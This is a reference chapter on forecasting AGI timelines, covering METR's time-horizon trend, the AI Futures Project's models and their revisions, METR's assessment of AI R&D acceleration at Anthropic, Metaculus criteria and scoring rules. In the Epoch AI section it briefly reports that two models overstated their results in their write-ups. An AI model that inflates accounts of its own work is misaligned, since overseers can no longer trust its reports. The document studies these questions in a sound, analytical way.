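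METR's November update included tasks of this second kind. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release.

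These results are hard to extrapolate because two grades a year apart are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters who use the time horizon to predict AGI have to assume that progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgement, perhaps with a delay. If it doesn't, models could complete year-long software projects while people still decide which projects are worth doing. In METR's earlier research, models did substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole than when a program scored it, which is some reason for caution about that assumption.

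*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tried to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work. It compared data published by OpenAI and Google on how well their models do on tasks inside the companies with the horizons inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

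A gap almost certainly exists, because OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the share of tasks that nobody could complete as described. The model in the earlier example has a horizon of 13 minutes at 80% success. If 19% of tasks of every length are impossible, it must complete almost 99% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon then falls to about 24 seconds, a 32-fold drop, though its ability hasn't changed. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to the comparison, but we can't tell from a ratio of 33 how much of the gap they explain.

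More important for forecasting, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Impossible tasks can't easily explain the slower growth, because a constant share of them would divide every horizon by the same number and leave the growth rate unchanged. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, and a few months is a short period. But if the difference in growth continued for another year, it would be a good reason to stop using METR's doubling time to predict dates for anything beyond benchmark performance.

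### Failures that an average hides

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon tends to succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found more generally that all of a model's runs on the same task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore often doesn't help, and a model with a 40-hour horizon probably fails almost every time at some kinds of week-long work.

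Models with the same average score can also differ in consistency. Suppose one model always fails the same three easy questions in a hundred and never any others. It scores 97% whether it has to answer each question correctly once or five times in a row. A model with a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try would also score 97% on a single try, but only about 86% (0.97⁵) over five.

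Failures are easier to work around when they always occur on the same questions, because users can learn to avoid those questions. But if people can answer those questions, the model falls short of HLMI, however reliable it is on the rest. A milestone such as the Automated Coder allows for more failures, as long as the AI is useful enough overall.

METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99% success because the estimate would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin it. Since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar too. With the slope from the earlier example, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only 12 minutes at 99%. If the trend at 99% is similar, raising that horizon to 40 hours would take another 7.7 doublings, or more than two years at the recent rate.

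## Models that turn trends into dates

Extending METR's trend line to a working year assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. Progress could slow down if companies run short of chips, money or electricity, or speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project has built a series of forecasting models that allow for both. Since April 2025, its forecast dates have moved by years in each direction, and the biggest shifts came when the group revised its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

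### How the model works

The model follows a leading AI company through a series of milestones, of which these four matter most.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
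| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | Outdo the best humans by twice as much as they outdo the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task |

The AI Futures Project originally based its model on METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model extends the trend to that point. It ties the horizon to effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) rather than to calendar time. Suppose that the horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples, and that an Automated Coder needs ten more doublings. It would then need about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times today's effective compute. Reaching that level would take 4.8 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 6.8 years if it grows fivefold.

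The growth of effective compute depends on how many chips the company has and how fast its researchers find better algorithms. Finding them takes computing power for experiments and labour from both people and AI. As AI improves, it supplies more of the labour, so better algorithms arrive sooner and improve the AI further.

Coding is only part of this research. The model also tracks research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder lets a company set up its experiments faster, but people may still choose the wrong ones. The second stage of the model lasts until AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates towards superintelligence or slows down until the company gets more chips.

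The group runs the model many times to get probabilities, drawing each input at random from a range the forecaster finds plausible. If 30% of the runs produce an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, the forecast is a 30% chance of one by then. The group says that only some of the inputs are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

### The curve behind AI 2027

The first version accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, meaning AI as productive as the company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. This differs slightly from an Automated Coder. With every input at its median, the simpler of the group's two methods gave a date of September 2028 if the time horizon grew exponentially, and January 2027 if it grew faster than exponentially.

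In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal criticised the faster curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within a few years, and the forecast date barely depends on how good AI is now. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. Making today's horizon a thousand times shorter adds about ten doublings, so it would delay a forecast that originally needed ten by only 11 months, compared with 50 months on an exponential curve.

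The AI Futures Project defends the general shape of the curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a decent reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took only 2% less, ten doublings would take 46 months instead of 33.

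The choice of curve still mattered a great deal after the group rebuilt the model. When Kokotajlo used an exponential curve and left his other inputs unchanged, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. If he also used the faster growth of recent years, the date was 2030. The horizon had been growing faster since 2024, but he leaned against taking this as the start of the bend. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and he suspected the cause was temporary, because companies were rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning and could not do so for long.

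In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's date came from Kokotajlo's median, which was roughly 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, and not from the model. That median rested on an intuition that AI was already very good at most things except long projects, and that companies mainly needed to train it on those. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time of publication, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The timelines forecast mostly explained the team's reasoning afterwards. titotal's criticism therefore removes much of the numerical support for 2027 but doesn't address the intuition behind the date.

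### The rebuild of December 2025

With Lifland's inputs at their medians, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divides the five years roughly like this:

| What changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
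| Research needs computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item corrected a mistake. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research and then got no better, algorithms would improve twice as fast for ever. A one-off doubling should instead give a burst of faster progress that fades, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The old model also had too steep a rise in AI's contribution on the way to full automation, about half of which came from a bug.

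The old model gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he had set his own at 2030 to allow for errors he suspected but hadn't found. Nobody could have derived that adjustment from the data, and the rebuild later shifted the forecast in the same direction.

The dates then moved earlier again. The August figures below come from Lifland and colleagues, and the others come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

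| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the April change came from measurements. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, the two forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one. He made this change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and measurements could not settle which figure was right. On an exponential curve with a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

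### Extrapolating coding uplift

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, has a clearer threshold. If the engineers work many times faster with AI than without it, the company plainly depends on the AI much more than on them. Lifland and colleagues consider a model with three inputs the best simple way to date the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians for the inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19:

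t = 5 months × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 months × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August, this gives May 2028. Here is what happens when one input changes and the other two stay the same:

| Input changed | New value | Reason for trying it | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's trial | 8.9 | April 2030 |
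| Uplift today | 1.2 | High estimate from METR's trial | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today | 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | Anthropic's surveys, adjusted | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | Twice Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | March 2030 |
| Threshold | 32 | Median in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Threshold | 40 | Twice Kokotajlo's median | 5.3 | October 2028 |

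The forecast date is most sensitive to a proportional error in the doubling time. Making the doubling time twice as long delays the date by 21 months, while doubling the threshold delays it by only five. In practice, though, today's uplift matters most, because estimates of it vary so widely. An estimate of 4 rather than 1.04 makes uplift minus one 75 times as large and shifts the date by more than two and a half years.

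Nobody knows this number, even though it concerns work that people are doing now. METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20% in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe problems with the follow-up in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI, so the trial probably lost the people whom AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The resulting speedup estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 are therefore probably too low.

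The survey figure of a 4x productivity uplift may well be too high. It is the geometric mean of what Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. METR (2026) had criticised the use of a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and earlier research showing that people estimate such uplift badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that resolving the disagreement could change forecasts. Its author would substantially shorten their timelines if they learned that uplift was much higher than they thought, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if they learned it was much lower.

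Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but lines of code don't show how much research output has grown. If coding and everything else used to matter equally to a researcher's output, the standard economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) implies that eight times as much code alone multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The gain is smaller if AI's code is wordier or worse than the code people wrote.

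Surveys may be better evidence of how fast uplift is growing than of its level, provided staff exaggerate by a similar proportion each time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the Mythos Preview model was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, partly out of respect for Lifland and for Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both felt that growth was slower. The growth estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the starting figure, because that figure is so close to one. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5, uplift minus one grew only sixfold.

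Forecasters can thus share a model and still disagree. These are the August forecasts of the post's three authors for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
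| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters thought the Automated Coder might come very soon, and their early dates nearly agree, but their late dates are forty years apart. The group was somewhat reassured that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three measures.

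### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much better evidence about AI's effect on research became available in November 2026, though only part of it is public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks investigating at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

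The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

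When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. Another explanation it offers is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case Anthropic's scores alone could be the better guide. Any forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right.

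Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Adding the internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't test those models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might do so soon.

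Outside readers have to take much of this on trust and cannot check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold progress back. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and it listed what it could not discuss. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. None of this suggests that METR slanted its conclusions.

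Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

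A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers themselves work far more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. If only the algorithms speed up, and not the growth in training compute, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace at which effective compute grows. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's findings, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
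2. Algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of this, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks it may need to be about 10.

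Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is striking, but staff reports are the kind of evidence METR criticised in May. The figure also fits badly with the August forecast. Starting from Kokotajlo's uplift of 2, with a doubling every five months, coding uplift should have reached only about 2.5 in November. Either Kokotajlo's starting value was far too low, METR's estimate is too high, or Cotra's simple formula exaggerates how much labour it takes to speed up progress.

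### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, based on roughly 80% of METR's speed-up (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). That put progress about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In August, the probability of a speed-up this large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

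They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
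| Use Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods depend on figures from or about Anthropic, so the agreement among the six dates is weaker evidence than it appears. If the staff reports are inflated and the true total speed-up is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. With a total speed-up of 1.4, AI's share would be only about 1.3, close to the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

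The last method shows what assumptions the model needs in order to fit. The group kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about the right amount. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The dates became later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

Epoch AI tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. These results make it hard to believe that AI had the taste of a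 median researcher in September. The comparison slightly favours humans, since Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. Companies also have better models than the public does. But the study is direct evidence about the skill that matters most in the forecasting model's second stage, whereas the 1.7 is evidence about that skill only if the rest of the forecasting model is right.

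AI without good taste could still speed up research a lot, for example by letting people with good taste run many more experiments. In that case, the 1.7 would be real but the February date would be wrong.

A single event that the model gave a 4% chance can't refute it. But the authors concluded that the model had gone wrong, and they could not establish why. The December 2025 rebuild had moved the date by two years because it gave AI a smaller effect on research before full automation, and the model then underestimated that effect. The old model's reasoning was worse, but its conclusion on this point has so far been more accurate, so fixing a model's mistakes is not enough reason to trust it more.

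The size of the change also rests on judgement. Suppose the authors had fully trusted the model's 4% chance that the speed-up was real, and that an investigation like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After METR's report, they should then have raised the chance to 25% (0.032 out of 0.128). The authors had always said they didn't fully trust the model, so it was reasonable for them to move further than this. How much further depended on how far they trusted METR, which no trend measures.

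### When feedback runs away

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not necessarily lead to superintelligence within months. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then keeps speeding up only if each doubling of the total research ever done more than doubles software efficiency. If efficiency quadruples, the next doubling of research needs twice as much work but has four times as many researchers, so it takes half as long. If efficiency only doubles, the next doubling takes as long as the last. If efficiency rises by only 41%, the next doubling takes 41% longer, and progress slows down.

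The need for experiments makes the condition harder to meet, because extra researchers help little if they're all waiting for the same chips. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research by only 41%. Each doubling of research then has to more than quadruple software efficiency. The strictest form of the objection puts a ceiling on the pace of progress. If half of research time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast researchers can only double the pace. Cotra estimates that algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, so if METR is right, the ceiling can't be that low.

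The AI Futures Project thinks better research taste could compensate for the shortage of chips, since researchers learn more from well-chosen experiments for the same computation. It asked whether improvements in taste could sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips or better coding. The answer depends on how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median researcher does, how fast AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 model's median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last, so taste alone wasn't enough, though it was in 38% of the runs. In the earlier *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

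For these reasons Lifland's version of the model gave only a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised the three-year figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly to allow for automation outside software. In August the group added another source of delay. A company has to train a new model before it benefits fully from better algorithms, and training takes time however clever the researchers are.

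Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that a shortage of experiments is about to stop the feedback, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to investigate.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This is an objection to going straight from a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher to one for top-expert-dominating AI. METR measured the speed-up on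 well-specified tasks, and the AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough. If the chasm persists, AI could take over the research at Anthropic in 2027 and still be a mediocre judge of legal strategy or foreign policy for years afterwards. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capability, but this is not an objection to a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

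## How predictions are made testable

The AI Futures Project could tell in November 2026 that its model had gone wrong, because METR estimated a speed-up so large that the model had given it less than a 4% chance. Forecasts of AGI are rarely checked this way. Before anyone can grade such a forecast, the forecaster has to specify what counts as the event and who decides whether it has happened. Grading also requires a fair way to turn probabilities into a score.

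### Resolution criteria

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has run two questions about AGI since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) is easier to satisfy than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Each question has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
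|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winogrande or a similar test of ambiguous sentences | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on the multiple-choice test MMLU |
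| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT maths from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
| Acting | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people, given suitable robot hardware |

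Barnett's question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that they have one, or when a committee of Barnett and two AI experts votes that one exists, whichever comes first.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
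| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier by about forty years between 2020 and February 2025, then moved later by three and a half years over the next eight months. Part of the second change occurred because any median forecast moves later as time passes without the event. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,800 over those eight months, so the medians don't show how far individuals changed their minds.

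A system can meet a condition without having the ability that the condition stands for. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions were in its training data. A high score may therefore partly reflect memory. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that none of the four conditions for general AI tests long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. On Manifold, where people trade predictions for play money, traders in a very small market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable describing the system that settles the Metaculus question as AGI.

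The criteria can just as easily exclude a capable system. A system that could do every desk job but couldn't build a model car would not count as general AI. In the weaker question, a capable system might not qualify because its developers may be unwilling or unable to say how many SAT exams were in its training data. A judge in the Turing test could ask for something that the developer's terms of service forbid, and a refusal would reveal the machine however intelligent it was. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes this test as the hardest of the four because it's the only one with an opponent. The resolution date could then depend mostly on when somebody organises a suitable contest, and on its pass mark. In another Metaculus question about a long Turing test, the machine passes if half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants,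 which is one person if there are five.

These faults are visible because the conditions are written down. The State of AI Report, a yearly review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, normally states its conditions too. According to State of AI Report (2026), each of its predictions has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", and the next year's edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine new predictions. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. The last, which reads in full "AGI 2027", gives a date but no threshold for what counts as AGI.

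This prediction has a deadline but no event that anyone can check. The Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that in a year some people will say AGI is here and others will say it's far away, and nobody will be able to prove either group wrong. Lee also considers the defence that leaving out a definition may be more honest, since any definition largely decides the answer. A strict definition gives a late date, while a loose one may already be satisfied.

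*Correction: the last sentence should begin "A strict definition gives a late date".*

But Benaich could have given a date for each of several definitions, which would have been both honest and checkable.

A prediction that names a specific event can still be hard to grade. Another of the nine predictions is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a leading lab's closed model. If the lab kept the theft quiet, the prediction could come true without the public knowing.

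### Letting a panel decide

The expert panel LEAP decides its question about AGI by whether more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists. The panel has a written definition, but nobody will test a machine against strong professionals in every desk job, so people have to weigh incomplete evidence. A panel meeting in 2040 can also use tests that don't exist yet and ignore a technicality that would make a fixed rule give the wrong answer.

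The drawback is that panellists now have to forecast opinion. A panellist might think there is a 70% chance that AGI will exist by 2040 but only a 50% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it exists. Their answer to LEAP's question should be 50%, but a reader who took that as their estimate of whether AGI will exist would be 20 percentage points too low. Panellists who both forecast and vote could also vote in favour of their own predictions, though one vote matters little in a panel of hundreds.

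The options given to a panel also affect its forecasts. LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events up to 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. A member who expected much less progress than that had to predict votes among three scenarios that all seemed too fast.

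Some forecasts can only be scored using the judgement of a hypothetical panel of experts. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Earlier researchers had often measured such progress by how well models predict text, but this misses improvements such as training models to reason. The survey instead relied on such a panel, which would use benchmarks and other investigations to compare the models' economic value. This describes the quantity better than a text-prediction score, but nobody can strictly score the forecasts unless someone convenes the panel or finds an acceptable substitute.

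Naming the judges in advance also helps. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts". One trader wanted to bet but objected to that rule because they considered people in the industry biased.

### Scoring probabilities

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule gives each forecast a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36.

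The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 from saying 60% and 0.40 from saying 100%. Without the squaring, the same person could lower their expected error by exaggerating, from 0.48 for saying 60% to 0.40 for saying 100%.

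A good score on one event is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, and you initially think the first is nine times as likely to have the right probability. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets a much better score. But the event was only six times as likely if 60% was right, so the odds still favour the first forecaster by three to two.

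For AGI, even one result could take a very long time. Barnett's question, for example, doesn't close until December 2199. But a distribution over dates contains a forecast for every year. The invented distribution near the start of this reference gave an event a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030. If 2027 passes without the event, the chance for 2028 becomes 15 out of the remaining 90, or 17%. Here is how that forecaster would score against a sceptic who gives 2% every year, if the event arrives in 2030.

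| Year | Event arrives? | Forecaster's chance | Brier score | Sceptic's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.000 |
| 2028 | No | 17% | 0.028 | 2% | 0.000 |
| 2029 | No | 16% | 0.026 | 2% | 0.000 |
| 2030 | Yes | 14% | 0.735 | 2% | 0.960 |

The sceptic leads by about 0.06 in total at the end of 2029, then loses by 0.16 once the event happens. Yearly scores can therefore favour the wrong person for a long time. They also test only the early part of a distribution. Two people with medians of 2060 and 2100 might give nearly the same chances for the next five years, and five years without the event would provide almost no evidence about which of them was right.

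Forecasters can instead use the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which is also a proper scoring rule. The choice of rule matters most when something unlikely happens. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores differ clearly, because the first person gave the event a hundred times the probability that the second did.

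### Indicators that resolve sooner

Forecasters can get feedback earlier by predicting things that should change on the way to AGI. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict benchmark scores, revenues, coding uplift and public opinion for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an earlier survey that included five benchmarks related to AI research. One was FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a program can check. The median forecast for its score at the end of 2025 was 40%. Epoch AI gives two starting scores, 2% and 24%, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record. A forecast of 40% implies much more progress from 2% than from 24%, so grading it fairly requires knowing what was public when each person answered.

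Each kind of indicator needs its own precautions. Questions about benchmarks resolve quickly, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and developers may train for them. Revenue is harder to inflate this way, but a forecaster has to say whether it means a year's actual revenue or a recent month's multiplied by twelve. Time horizons depend on the tasks used to measure them. LEAP's members predicted how long the longest horizon at 80% success would be by the end of 2026, but METR's estimates can change when it changes its tasks, as they did in January 2026. A question about time horizons should therefore name the version of the test.

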